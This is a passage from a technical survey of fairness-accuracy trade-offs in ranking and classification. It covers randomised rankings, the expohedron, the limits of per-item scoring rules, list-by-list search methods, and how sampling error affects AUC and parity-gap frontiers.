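A biased coin reaches every other point on the line between the two rankings. With a 5/6 probability of heads, the gap is 0.625, the same as at 0.12, and the AUC is about 0.917. Any coin with a probability of heads from 1/2 to 5/6 dominates 0.12. With lotteries allowed, the frontier is the straight line from 0.05 to 0.29, not a line through all three dots.

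Randomisation can help classifiers too. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which the only deterministic classifiers that accept both groups at the same rate are those that accept everybody or nobody, and each has a loss of 1/2. A classifier that accepts some people with a probability between 0 and 1 can meet the same condition with a loss of 3/8.

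### Fair on average, unfair each time

The coin produces either a list with a gap of 0.75 or one with no gap, so no candidate is ranked in a list with the expected gap of 0.375. If the employer interviews four people, a1, a2 and b1 get interviews either way, and the coin decides whether the last place goes to a3 or b2. The one who loses the toss still gets no interview, even though the procedure is fairer than a fixed ranking.

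Ex ante fairness is fairness of the procedure, and ex post fairness is fairness of the list it produces. A lottery can be fair ex ante and unfair ex post. For example, a coin toss between the bonuses of 0.19 and 0.32 produces either a list that favours group a by 0.25 or one that favours group b by 0.25. The signed gaps average to zero, so the lottery looks perfectly fair by that measure, but the absolute gaps average to 0.25. An analyst reporting on a lottery should therefore state which average they used.

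Accuracy also varies from draw to draw. *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers* (2026) focuses on this risk, namely how much the quality of a given list might change when a ranker reorders it, rather than on the ranker's average performance.

One compromise is to randomise only among lists that are each acceptable. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) draws random lists that all meet lower and upper limits on each group's representation near the top. The method works even if the operator has only an order of candidates and no scores. A group rule may push particular people down, so *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (2021) uses a lottery over rankings that meet group limits to spread that burden among them. With such methods, the group guarantee holds in every list, while the individual guarantee holds only on average.

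The loss matters less when the ranking is repeated many times. A search engine may answer the same query thousands of times, so a page that ranks low for one user ranks high for another, and the exposure it receives is close to its average. This makes mixing easy to defend in search. A job applicant usually gets only one ranking per vacancy, so mixing is much harder to justify to them.

### Tracing the exact frontier for mixtures

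*Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (Kletti, Renders and Loiseau, 2022) gives a method for computing the whole frontier exactly for repeated rankings. The method considers mixtures of all possible orders of the items, including orders that no bonus or other adjustment would produce.

Usefulness is the sum of each item's relevance times its exposure, which equals DCG when the exposures are the logarithmic weights. Someone must also choose a target exposure for each item, for example in proportion to its relevance. Unfairness is the Euclidean distance between the items' actual exposures and these targets.

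Two items have relevances of 0.55 and 0.45. First place is worth 1 and second place 0.63, and dividing the total of 1.63 in proportion to relevance gives targets of 0.90 and 0.73. Sorting by relevance gives the less relevant item only 0.63. If the operator instead puts the more relevant item first in 72% of searches and second in the rest, both items reach their targets, and usefulness falls by about 1.2%. The frontier runs from this mixture to always putting the more relevant item first.

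Each ranking corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the items' exposures. With two items there are two such points, and mixtures of the rankings fill the segment between them. With three items, the six rankings are the corners of a flat hexagon. With n items, the possible rankings are the corners of a polytope called the expohedron, which contains exactly the average exposures that mixtures can produce. To check whether a target is achievable, the operator confirms that, for each k, the exposures of the k least exposed items add up to at least the total weight of the bottom k places, and that the exposures of all the items add up to the total weight of all the places.

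Kletti and colleagues trace the frontier through this shape as follows:

1. Start at the target, where unfairness is zero.
2. Move in the direction that raises usefulness fastest while keeping total exposure constant.
3. On reaching the surface, continue along that face in the direction that now raises usefulness fastest.
4. Repeat on smaller and smaller faces until usefulness is at its maximum.

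The steps above work because points with equal unfairness form a sphere around the target, while points with equal usefulness form a plane. The fairest point on each plane is where it just touches a sphere, and the steps visit these points in order. The resulting path has at most n − 1 straight segments in the space of exposures, and finding it takes time proportional to n² log n.

The operator then has to turn a chosen point into actual rankings. The algorithm draws a line from one corner through the point until it reaches a face, so that the point is a mixture of that corner and a point on the face. It repeats this with the point on the face until only corners remain. For a list of n items, the result is a mixture of at most n rankings. A list of 100 items therefore needs at most 100 rankings, while the earlier method could need 9,802. Delivering the rankings at random can make their actual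 proportions differ from the intended ones, so Kletti and colleagues schedule them in a fixed sequence that keeps the proportions as close as possible to the intended ones throughout.

The table gives the method's average time per query in seconds, measured on a laptop using two public search data sets and queries with fewer than 100 items.

| Task | Method | TREC | MSLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frontier | Expohedron | 0.08 | 0.02 |
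| Whole frontier | Quadratic program, many weights | 0.84 | 15.2 |
| One point into rankings | Expohedron | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| One point into rankings | Earlier decomposition | 2.26 | 29.2 |

The quadratic program found the same frontier by varying a weight, which works because allowing mixtures makes the frontier convex. A much simpler method gives a temporary bonus to any item that has received too little exposure so far, then sorts again for the next search. Its results were almost indistinguishable from the true frontier, and it was quicker overall for up to several thousand searches, but nobody has proved that it always works.

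The exact method needs a target that gives more relevant items at least as much exposure as less relevant ones. Rounding errors also cause problems in long lists. More fundamentally, the method assumes the relevance scores are correct, so biased labels still affect its results.

### Other attention models and groups

The original expohedron assumes that attention depends only on an item's position in the ranking. In practice, a user who finds a good answer at the top may stop reading. *Pareto-Optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Rankings with a DBN Exposure Model* (2022) extends the method to this case. In the dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) model, the user may give up after any item and is more likely to stop after a relevant one. With the paper's settings, the item in second place gets an exposure of 0.185 if the item above it has a relevance of 0.9, but 0.465 if that item has a relevance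 of 0.1.

Total exposure now varies from ranking to ranking, which tilts the polytope, but the same kind of path still traces the frontier. The number of steps grows with n³. On the TREC data, computing the frontier took about one second per query, and turning a point into rankings took about another second. The simple bonus method again came close to the frontier and took 0.06 seconds to produce 1,000 rankings. A learned model took almost eight minutes to train and fell short of the frontier.

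Both papers set a target for each item. *Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) sets one for each group. A group's total exposure can be divided among its items in many ways, so the operator has more freedom to keep the most relevant items high. The frontier is still a chain of straight segments, but it now runs across the faces of the polytope, and the number of faces it will cross cannot be known in advance. The exact calculation became slow even on test lists of 8 to 20 items.

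Mai and colleagues therefore approximate the frontier by replacing its chain of segments with arcs on the sphere where all the polytope's corners lie. The arcs pass through a few exactly calculated points, and the computation grows with n³√n times the number of these points. On the two search data sets, a version with few exact points took 0.47 and 0.99 seconds per query, against 1.23 and 4.45 for a quadratic program that found 20 points. More exact points brought the curve closer to the true frontier. The simple bonus method did badly here. Whatever its strength, it reached only one balance of fairness and accuracy on each data set, so its good results for individual items may not carry over to groups.

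### Rising prices and sudden drops

Theorists have studied the shape of the achievable frontier mostly for binary classification. Menon and Williamson, in *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), proved that the frontier is convex for a common class of measures. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024), proved the same for any disparity measure that is linear in the classifier's decisions, such as the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. Convexity means that each further equal cut in disparity reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

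The frontier cannot have a dent, because a coin toss can decide which of two classifiers to use for each person. If one classifier has an error of 10% and a disparity of 0.3, and another has 14% and 0.1, then using each for half the people gives 12% and 0.2, and the frontier must be at least this good. When scores vary continuously across a large population, the best classifiers do not need to randomise, because small changes in each group's cut-off achieve the same trade-offs. When many people share the same score, Zeng and colleagues find that the best classifier may have to randomise.

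*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the continuous case, every classifier on the frontier minimizes some weighted sum of error and disparity, so varying the weights can find all of them. For equal acceptance rates, the analyst need not try weights above the larger group's share of the population, which is 0.5 if the groups are equally large. The eight candidates differ from this case because they are few and a single ranking cannot average two others. The accuracy lost per unit of disparity removed falls from 0.50 to 0.10 across them instead of rising.

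In *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier*, Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that fairness cannot drop suddenly along the frontier when unfairness is measured by equalised odds, which compares the groups' true positive and true negative rates. If it did, a classifier at the edge of the drop could copy the more accurate classifier's decisions for a small part of the population, gaining accuracy for a small change in fairness.

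Accuracy can fall suddenly as fairness improves. In one artificial example, accuracy fell only slightly up to a point, then dropped by more than 0.2 in a single jump, leaving both groups worse off. When Tang and colleagues optimised a separate classifier for each group on the same data, accuracy fell steeply but continuously.

The cliff does not contradict the convexity results, because the classifiers that showed it could not randomise. Choosing at random between the classifiers on either side of the drop would give the trade-offs on the straight line between them. The same argument should hold for mixtures of rankings, since AUC and the signed parity gap are both averages over pairs, but none of these proofs covers rankings.

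A family of single rankings can have breaks in its frontier for a more ordinary reason. With 1,000 people in each group, swapping two neighbours from different groups changes the parity gap by only 0.000002, so raising a bonus moves the ranking across the plane in tiny steps. But if accuracy dips and then recovers along the way, the filter removes all the rankings in the dip and leaves a break. The break may therefore come from the adjustment used, and a different adjustment may produce good rankings there.

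## How far the family falls short of the best achievable ranking

The dominance filter keeps the rankings with bonuses of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.29 because no other bonus beats them. It cannot find a better ranking that no bonus produces. With only eight candidates, a computer can check every possible order, and some are better.

The order b1, a1, a2, a3, a4, b2, b3, b4, for example, has an AUC of 0.9375 and a parity gap of 0.5. The bonus of 0.05 gives the same AUC but a gap of 0.75, so this order dominates it. The order keeps the model's ranking within both groups, but no bonus can produce it. b1 needs a bonus above 0.28 to pass a1, and a bonus that large also lifts b2 past a3 and a4.

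The next table gives the smallest parity gap available at each level of accuracy, with a group bonus, with any merge that keeps the order within each group, and with any of the 40,320 possible orders.

| AUC of at least | Group bonus | Any merge | Any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not reached | not reached | 0.125 |
| 0.9375 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

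The last column is an upper bound that nobody could reach in practice. Its rankings put a4 above a3 because a4 turned out to do well, which could not have been known when the ranking was made. The achievable frontier uses only the information available at that point, so for a large population it lies below this upper bound and, usually, above the family frontier.

The size of the shortfall depends on how the analyst measures accuracy. Suppose accuracy means closeness to the model's own scores, with each reversed pair weighted by its score difference. Removing the parity gap requires reversing seven of the fifteen mixed pairs that group a leads. Reversing the seven with the smallest score differences loses the least accuracy, and a bonus of 0.29 reverses exactly those. A bonus family for two groups therefore lies on the achievable frontier by this measure, but it can fall well short by AUC,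 as the table shows.

### One scoring rule for many lists

The eight candidates form a single list, but most operators rank many lists. An employer might set a bonus in January and apply it to every vacancy that year. The bonus is part of a scoring rule because each applicant's adjusted score depends only on their own score and group. Curves, geometric repair and xOrder's interpolated scores also work this way.

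Singh and colleagues ask whether such a rule can reach every trade-off if the operator has unlimited data. They assume that the operator knows each item's true relevance and group, and can design the rule for exactly the mix of lists that will arrive. Their objective for each list is

trade-off = α × usefulness − (1 − α) × unfairness

Usefulness is the list's DCG. Unfairness is the difference between the two groups' averages of relevance multiplied by position weight, and is set to zero if the list contains only one group.

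Scoring works for usefulness because each item contributes separately, so sorting by relevance gives the most useful order of any list. Unfairness depends on the whole list. Moving a member of group a up one place may narrow the gap in one list and widen it in another, depending on how many members of each group are present and where they rank. A score computed for each person separately cannot account for the rest of the list.

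The proof uses only two types of item, one from each group, with the same relevance. Every order is then equally useful, so rankings can differ only in fairness. A rule that scores the two types differently must put either all of group a first or all of group b first. The table shows the results for lists of three equally relevant applicants, using the logarithmic weights 1, 0.63 and 0.50.

| List | Group a first | Group b first | Best order |
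|---|---|---|---|
| One from a, two from b | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.12 (b, a, b) |
| Two from a, one from b | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.12 (a, b, a) |

Putting group a first is better for one of the lists and worse for the other. If each applicant is equally likely to come from either group, both kinds of list occur, and always putting the same group first gives an average gap of 0.28, whichever group it is. Placing the lone applicant in the middle would reduce the average to 0.09, but this requires looking at the whole list. Choosing a new bonus for each list would help only partly, because it would still put one group entirely above the other.

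Singh and colleagues prove the general result for any α below 1, provided that the place weights do not fall in equal steps. They need this condition because their proof compares each scored order only with its reverse. The shortfall can exist even when the steps are equal. For example, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, the lone applicant creates a gap of 0.75 in first or last place and no gap in second place.

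Randomising the scores does not remove the problem. In the Plackett–Luce model, a standard way to randomise rankings, each item's score is a fixed number plus independent random noise. The noise sometimes places every member of one group above every member of the other in a list where the reverse order would be fairer. A ranker that matches the random one but reverses the order only in those cases has a smaller expected gap. In the three-applicant example, scores drawn purely at random give an average gap of about 0.22, which is smaller than under either fixed rule but more than twice the smallest achievable gap.

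For lists of nine with equal relevance, the proof guarantees a shortfall of at least 0.05 × (1 − α) on the trade-off score. In a simulation of 500 random lists, the shortfall was about six times as large, because the best rankings interleave the groups, which a scoring rule cannot do. The shortfall shrank as the two groups' relevance diverged, and it disappeared when one group was so much more relevant that usefulness alone determined the order.

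This argument applies when unfairness is measured list by list. Singh and colleagues also consider averaging the difference between the groups over all lists before taking its magnitude, as a film service might to check whether a category reaches enough viewers overall. Their evidence for this measure is weaker. They compare the best of 120 scoring rules with a linear program that should find the optimum, but the program does worse than the best scoring rule at two of the eleven values of α, so at least part of the comparison is wrong.

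Scoring should do better when the gap is averaged over lists, because each placement then adds a fixed amount to it. For any weighting of usefulness against the gap, the best order comes from multiplying each item's relevance by a factor for its group and sorting. An operator who can mix two such rules can also reach the points between them. A search engine that answers millions of queries may therefore lose little by scoring, while an employer who needs each shortlist to be fair may lose much more.

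### Building each list separately

The alternative to a fixed rule is to predict relevance without considering fairness, then search for a good order for each list as it arrives. Checking every order is practical only for very short lists, so Singh and colleagues test two shortcuts.

The greedy method sorts each group by relevance and fills the list from the top. At each position it tries the best remaining member of each group, calculates the trade-off score of the list so far, and keeps the better choice. The result can fall short of the best ranking because a choice that scores well early may create an imbalance that later choices cannot correct.

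Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial lists. With a beam width of 4, it extends each list separately with the best remaining member of each group, which gives eight candidates, and keeps the best four. After filling the last place, it returns the highest-scoring list. Both methods are fast because the initial sort takes most of the computation.

The main test uses artificial data, so that the true optimum is known. There are five types of item, with relevances from 1 to 5 and alternating groups, and each list contains eight items drawn from them with repetition. For each of eleven values of α, the researchers compared five approaches:

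- exhaustive search over every order of the eight items, which gives the achievable frontier
- beam search
- the greedy method
- the best fixed scoring rule, found by trying all 120 orders of the five types
- a Plackett–Luce model trained on 50,000 lists to maximise the same trade-off score

The trained model's curve almost coincided with that of the best fixed rule, and both lay clearly inside the achievable frontier. The loss therefore came from scoring itself rather than from a failure in training. The greedy method did better than scoring and came close to the frontier when α was above 0.5. Beam search came closer still, especially when fairness had more weight, but it also missed the optimum at the lowest values of α.

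Some of the rankings that greedy and beam search miss may not be worth having. On this data, neither method ever places a less relevant item above a more relevant one from the same group, while exhaustive search can. Suppose a list has two items from group a, with relevances 5 and 1, and one from group b, with relevance 3. Sorting by relevance gives a gap of 0.86. Reversing this order reduces the gap to 0.14, because the measure counts relevance as well as position, but it also lowers usefulness from 7.4 to 5.4 and puts the most relevant item last, which few operators would want.

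### Real data and its complications

The COMPAS test uses 4,534 defendants. Singh and colleagues treat the tool's own violence score, from 1 to 10, as the true relevance, and build lists of ten people. They train on 10,000 lists and test on 2,000, measuring the gap between African-American and Caucasian defendants. Greedy and beam search use a relevance estimate for each person from a gradient-boosting model that explains 79% of the variation in the score.

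Beam search gave the best trade-offs. When α was below 0.2, it combined high usefulness with low unfairness, while the Plackett–Luce model gave up usefulness to reduce unfairness. At higher values of α, beam search did at least as well as the other two methods, and the differences narrowed as α approached 1. The researchers did not run the exhaustive search because ten items can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. The test therefore does not show how far beam search was from the best possible result.

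The Plackett–Luce model used a linear function of each person's features, whereas greedy and beam search used gradient boosting, which can fit more complicated patterns. Some of the advantage of greedy and beam search may therefore come from better predictions rather than from treating each list separately.

This problem also appears in practice, in a test on the MovieLens data set of 100,000 film ratings, with popular and unpopular films as the two groups. Greedy and beam search gave results similar to those of Plackett–Luce when they used a linear model to predict ratings, and did better only with gradient boosting. Neither model predicted ratings well, explaining 9% and 11% of the variation.

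On the German credit data, with sex as the attribute, both search methods beat two differently trained Plackett–Luce models. The greedy method did better than beam search when α was 0.2 or less. The relevance estimates were so noisy that the researchers sampled items at random, favouring higher estimates, instead of sorting strictly within each group. The data set has only 1,000 people, and the curves were irregular.

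The real-data results are therefore consistent with the theory, but the artificial test supports it much more strongly, because in that test the methods are given the same relevances and can be compared with the optimum.

Singh and colleagues limit their conclusions to two groups and one family of fairness measures. Scoring may be enough under definitions that treat fairness as a property of the score itself, for instance that it should reveal little about a person's group. Their proofs cover DCG and extend to NDCG, but not to mean average precision, another common measure of ranking quality, where they expect similar shortfalls. They present greedy and beam search as examples of list-by-list methods, not as rivals to the best existing ones, and both depend on how well the operator can predict relevance.

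### Repaired scores against neighbour swaps

Fair Bubble Sort, the neighbour-swapping method, is a different kind of benchmark because its result is provably optimal when every reversed pair counts equally. It has no such guarantee for the score-weighted distance, but Ferrara and colleagues compared it with an exact solver on 542 lists of 20, 50 or 100 items, and its distance was never more than 1.31 times the minimum. Its frontier is therefore probably close to the best achievable one for this measure of accuracy.

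They then ran it on four data sets. In COMPAS (7,214 people) and German credit (1,000 people), the sensitive attribute is age. The other two are less natural tests of fairness. The Law School data cover 18,692 students, ranked by admission test score, with undergraduate grades as the sensitive attribute. The Communities data cover 1,994 places, ranked by violent crime, with the poverty rate as the sensitive attribute.

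The most informative comparisons here are with families that repair the scores and then sort. Wasserstein repair applies a version of the geometric repair described earlier to 2, 3, 5 or 10 bands of the attribute. Residual repair uses no bands. It estimates the typical score at each value of the attribute from people with similar values, subtracts it, and ranks by a blend of the original score and the remainder. The researchers ran both families at strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

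Each cost ratio below is the score-weighted distance between a repaired ranking and the original ranking, divided by the same distance for Fair Bubble Sort's ranking at the same level of fairness.

| Data set | Wasserstein, median ratio | Wasserstein, highest | Residual, median ratio | Residual, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 2.1 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| German credit | 18 | 88 | 70 | 70 |
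| Law School | 1.3 | 11 | 49 | 189 |
| Communities | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Fair Bubble Sort lost less accuracy than Wasserstein repair in every comparison. Outside German credit, Wasserstein repair typically lost 1.3 to 2.1 times as much. The German credit ratios are much larger but mean little, because that ranking was nearly fair to begin with. Fair Bubble Sort could make it fair with an accuracy loss of about 0.0001, and almost any other loss looks large beside that.

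On COMPAS, removing every dominated model from the Wasserstein family could still leave rankings that lost about twice as much accuracy as necessary. The family also couldn't reach the highest levels of fairness, since its fairest ranking scored 0.96 out of 1.

The comparison favours Fair Bubble Sort, because that algorithm is designed to keep the weighted distance small. Ferrara and colleagues also measured NDCG over the top ten places, using the original scores as relevance. They compared Fair Bubble Sort with whichever version of LinkedIn's DetConstSort came closest to full fairness, at the same level of fairness.

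| Data set | DetConstSort | Fair Bubble Sort |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| German credit | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Law School | 1.000 | 0.932 |
| Communities | 0.944 | 0.826 |

DetConstSort, which Fair Bubble Sort had dominated on all four data sets, now wins on three of them. A variant of Fair Bubble Sort that penalizes swaps near the top more heavily reached 1.000 on all four. This is encouraging for the method, but a family close to the frontier on one accuracy measure can be well inside it on another. None of these figures is based on real outcomes.

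### Earlier evidence from xOrder

The 2023 study of xOrder, the method that merges two groups' sorted lists, tested how well rankings agreed with outcomes. Cui and colleagues used AUC and three measures of unfairness on data about reoffending, income, heart disease and intensive care. The detailed results show xOrder's advantage over a training penalty, constrained training and Kallus and Zhou's curve, mentioned earlier for a linear model.

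On the income data, the curve and xOrder both brought the two cross-group chances close together. But positives from group a outranked negatives from group b 89.6% of the time under xOrder, against 87.9% under the curve, so xOrder lost less accuracy in bringing them together. With the training sample reduced to 5,000 people, xOrder still had the smallest cross-group gap on new people, 0.01 against 0.02 for the others.

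The curve did worse with RankBoost, a model that combines many simple ranking rules. On the income and reoffending data, the curve could not bring the gap as low as xOrder did. RankBoost's scores were distributed differently in the training and test data, and the researchers suspect that a curve with one fixed shape works poorly under such a change, whereas xOrder's adjustment is more flexible.

These results show that the choice of adjustment can change a family's frontier substantially, even when every method starts from the same model, but they do not locate the achievable frontier. xOrder keeps the model's order within each group and may stop at a local optimum for intermediate weights, so an untested method might do better. It also turns its merged list into a scoring rule for new people, and on short lists that rule is subject to the limit that Singh and colleagues proved.

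### Why post-processing does so well in classification

The evidence from yes-or-no decisions is much more favourable. Cruz and Hardt extended the census comparison described earlier to a total of 11,000 models across six data sets and eleven test settings. Applying group thresholds to the single most accurate model still matched or beat everything else, within sampling error.

They argue that earlier studies had underrated post-processing for two reasons. Researchers often compared fairness methods built on different underlying models, so a method could look better only because its model was better. They also often required post-processing to equalise error rates exactly while letting other methods do so only approximately.

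To correct this, they introduced unprocessing, which takes a model trained to be fair and chooses new group thresholds for accuracy alone. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are, so any two models can then be compared under the same fairness limit. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. These models' advantage came from their scores, while the group thresholds set the level of fairness.

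Theory supports this finding. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proved in 2016 that if a model's predictions are close to the best possible, post-processing them is close to optimal among all predictors with equal error rates. Other researchers have constructed cases in which post-processing fails, but Cruz and Hardt saw no sign of such cases in their data. Their evidence covers only the methods they could run, so it can't rule out a better one that nobody has tried.

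Wilms and Heitz prove that there is no shortfall in a simplified setting. Each person has some probability of success given the available information, and the decision-maker gains from accepting people who succeed and loses from accepting people who fail. Fairness depends on the average benefit that each group receives. Under these conditions, every Pareto-optimal rule applies a cut-off on the probability of success for each group.

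Suppose a bank must accept applicants from each group at the same rate, and it accepts some with a 40% chance of repaying while rejecting others from the same group with a 70% chance. Swapping equal numbers of them leaves the group's acceptance rate unchanged and raises the bank's expected profit. The bank can keep swapping until it accepts everyone in the group whose chance of repaying is above some cut-off and nobody below it. The full proof extends this argument to other fairness measures by swapping people in proportions that keep the group's average benefit the same.

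The frontier therefore depends on the population, the gains and losses, and the fairness measure, not on whether developers change the data, the training or the finished scores. An analyst can trace it by trying many cut-offs for each group and discarding the dominated combinations. This requires only the distribution of success probabilities in each group, which is easier to estimate than an accurate prediction for every individual. In an artificial example with two groups, the researchers tried 1,000 cut-offs per group in both directions, about four million rules in total.

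Wilms and Heitz had to try rules that accept people below a cut-off as well as rules that accept people above it, because either kind can be optimal. For example, if the law required the same repayment rate among accepted borrowers in every group, a bank might do best by accepting the less promising applicants from one group. Critics call this cherry-picking, and it is a good reason to check what a Pareto-optimal rule does before adopting it. It also casts doubt on earlier estimates of the frontier, because two previous papers searched only rules that accept people above a cut-off. Wilms and Heitz argue that such a search can miss part of the true frontier.

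### Why these results do not transfer to lists

In classification, the family falls short mainly when the model's scores are poor, and better scores remove the shortfall. Singh and colleagues still find a shortfall in ranking when they assume perfect knowledge of relevance, so improving the model would not remove it in their setting.

One reason is that classification results treat fairness as an average over a whole population, so a lender that accepts too few people from one group in the morning can make up for it in the afternoon. An employer who wants every shortlist to be fair cannot offset a shortage in one list with an excess in another. A cut-off or bonus that is right on average will then be wrong for many lists, depending on who applied.

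The exchange argument also changes two decisions and leaves the others unchanged. This is possible in classification, at least when the bank has no fixed number of loans to give, but not in a ranking.

A ranking must also work for readers who stop at different points. If a recruiter might interview five people or ten, the five chosen must be among the ten. The theorem gives the best cut-offs for a single decision, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone accepted when there are five places would also be accepted when there are ten.

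These differences matter less for one long list. In a pool of 10,000 applicants to a single programme, the share of each group hardly varies from year to year, and taking the top 500 is close to an ordinary accept-or-reject decision. A well-chosen adjustment to good scores probably comes near the achievable frontier there, although none of these studies proves it. When lists have only eight or ten people and each list must be fair, a fixed bonus will probably fall short of the frontier.

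Operators with short lists can measure the shortfall themselves. A list of eight items has only 40,320 possible orderings to check, and the solver that Ferrara and colleagues used handled most lists of up to 100 items within three minutes each. For long lists, operators can usually only compare the family with stronger methods, such as beam search, or use a statistical bound on the achievable frontier.

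## Sampling error and false frontier points

The frontiers above are drawn as if each measured AUC and parity gap were exact, but an analyst measures both on a sample of people. Another sample from the same population would give somewhat different values and probably a different set of undominated rankings. Some points are on a measured frontier only because of sampling error, and on a chart they look the same as rankings that are undominated in the whole population.

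### Frontiers without any trade-off

The dominance filter finds a frontier even when the models' accuracy and unfairness are independent. In that case, the average number of survivors among n models is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, a sum given by Godfrey and colleagues. This is about 2.7 survivors among eight models and 5.2 among a hundred.

The number of survivors varies around this average. With eight unrelated models, three or more survive about 55% of the time, so the three survivors among the eight bonuses would not by themselves be evidence of a trade-off.

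With enough measures, the filter discards almost no models. Given twelve independent measures and unrelated models, the chance that a model beats a given rival on all twelve is 1 in 4,096. Fifty models form 2,450 ordered pairs, so the filter would discard fewer than one model on average. Ilienko and Jin (2026) prove in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* that, for n models, the turning point comes at about 2 log₂ n measures, beyond which the filter soon discards nothing. A long list of criteria can therefore make almost every ranking look defensible, though less so when the criteria overlap.

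Chance can also create dents in the frontier. *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2011) proves that, for points scattered uniformly at random over a square, weighted sums can find only between one half and five sixths of the frontier as the number of points grows. In simulations, the share is about 0.7. A point like the one for a bonus of 0.12, which lies behind the line between its neighbours, can therefore appear in data with no structure.

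The harmonic sum suits a pool of unrelated models, such as fifty models retrained with different settings. It suits a bonus family much less well because the members share one set of scores. Until the family reaches parity, each increase in the bonus narrows the gap or leaves it unchanged, so the members' order by fairness is fixed in advance. The frontier contains every ranking if AUC falls at every step, and only the fairest if AUC rises at every step.

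Even if AUC has no real trend along the family, the measured AUC wanders up and down because each step reverses a different set of pairs. If the steps were independent and equally likely to go either way, about eight of fifty bonuses would survive the filter on average, compared with 4.5 of fifty unrelated models. Most of the eight would have nearly the same AUC. A smooth family can therefore have a long frontier produced mainly by small random changes in AUC, which is a good reason to filter with a tolerance.

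### The size of the error in AUC

The usual formula for the standard error of an AUC comes from radiology. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, wanted to know how many scans a hospital needed to compare two imaging techniques. For P positives and N negatives, the formula is

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (P × N)}

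where A is the AUC. Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outrank one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outranks two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil found that the exact distribution of the scores matters little, and suggested the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

For an AUC of 0.80 measured on 200 positives and 800 negatives, Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.64. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.16, 5.3 and 56.8. Dividing their sum by 160,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0197, so the true AUC could plausibly lie between 0.76 and 0.84.

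The 160,000 positive–negative pairs are far from independent. Each positive takes part in 800 of them, so one badly scored positive makes hundreds of comparisons wrong. The standard error is therefore larger than the 0.001 that independent pairs would give.

The smaller class therefore determines most of the error. Doubling the negatives to 1,600 lowers the standard error only from 0.0197 to 0.0193, while doubling the positives to 400 lowers it to 0.0145. Halving the error requires four times as many positives and negatives.

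Neighbouring points on a frontier often differ by 0.01 of AUC or less. By Hanley and McNeil's sample-size formula, testing two rankings on separate groups of people requires about 12,000 positives and 12,000 negatives per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.80 and 0.81.

### Why the fairness axis is noisier

The parity gap has a standard error of the same kind, because the probability that a random member of group a outranks a random member of group b is itself an AUC, with group membership in place of the outcome label. The gap is the absolute difference between twice this probability and 1, so its standard error is twice that of the probability.

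Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in the test set belong to group b, and 20 of those 100 are positives. The next table shows the formula's results for this test set when both cross-group chances are 0.80.

| Measure | Smallest set of people it depends on | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of 0.80 | 200 positives | 0.020 |
| Parity gap of 0.20 | 100 members of group b | 0.056 |
| Cross-group gap of 0 | 20 positives in group b | 0.066 |

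The fairness figures are roughly three times as uncertain as the accuracy figure, although all of them come from the same 1,000 people. A chart that draws both axes to the same precision hides this difference. With 500 people from each group, the standard error of the parity gap would fall to 0.036, so an analyst who can choose the test set should include more people from the smaller group. This does not distort the parity gap, which compares one random member of each group regardless of group size, but the analyst must then reweight the overall AUC to match the real population.

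Taking the absolute value also biases the measured gap upward when the true gap is near zero. If a ranking treats the groups evenly in the population, its measured signed gap is equally likely to be positive or negative, but its absolute gap can't be negative. With a standard error of 0.06, the absolute gap would average about 0.05. An analyst who requires a measured gap below 0.02 from a sample this small will reject many rankings that are fair in the population.

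### Comparing rankings on the same people

The standard errors above describe one ranking at a time. To compare two rankings, an analyst needs the standard error of the difference, which is usually much smaller if both rankings cover the same people. If the test set happens to contain several successful candidates with poor scores, all the adjusted versions of the model rank them badly, so their AUCs fall together and the differences between them hardly change.

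*A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), the follow-up that Hanley and McNeil had announced, corrects the standard error of the difference for this correlation. When both AUCs have the same standard error, the formula is

SE of the difference = SE × √(2(1 − r))

where r is the correlation between the two measured AUCs. With standard errors of 0.0197, the difference between two AUCs has a standard error of 0.028 when they come from separate test sets, 0.009 when r is 0.9, and 0.003 when r is 0.99. Neighbouring members of a bonus family reverse only a few pairs, so their correlation is probably near the top of this range.

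When two models rank the same test cases, an analyst can be fairly sure that a bonus of 0.05 gives a more accurate ranking than one of 0.12 while having little idea whether the AUC at 0.05 is 0.78 or 0.82. For choosing within a family, the comparison matters more than the exact AUC. Comparing a family with someone else's published frontier loses this advantage unless both sets of rankings cover the same test cases.

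### Selected rankings look better than they are

If fifty unrelated models all had a true AUC of 0.80 and a standard error of 0.0197, the best measured AUC among them would average about 0.844, because the top model would be the one with the most favourable error. For fifty rankings whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, the best measured AUC would average 0.814, so the bias is smaller within a family but still present. The dominance filter selects on both axes, so the models that survive it tend to have favourable errors in their AUC, their gap or both.

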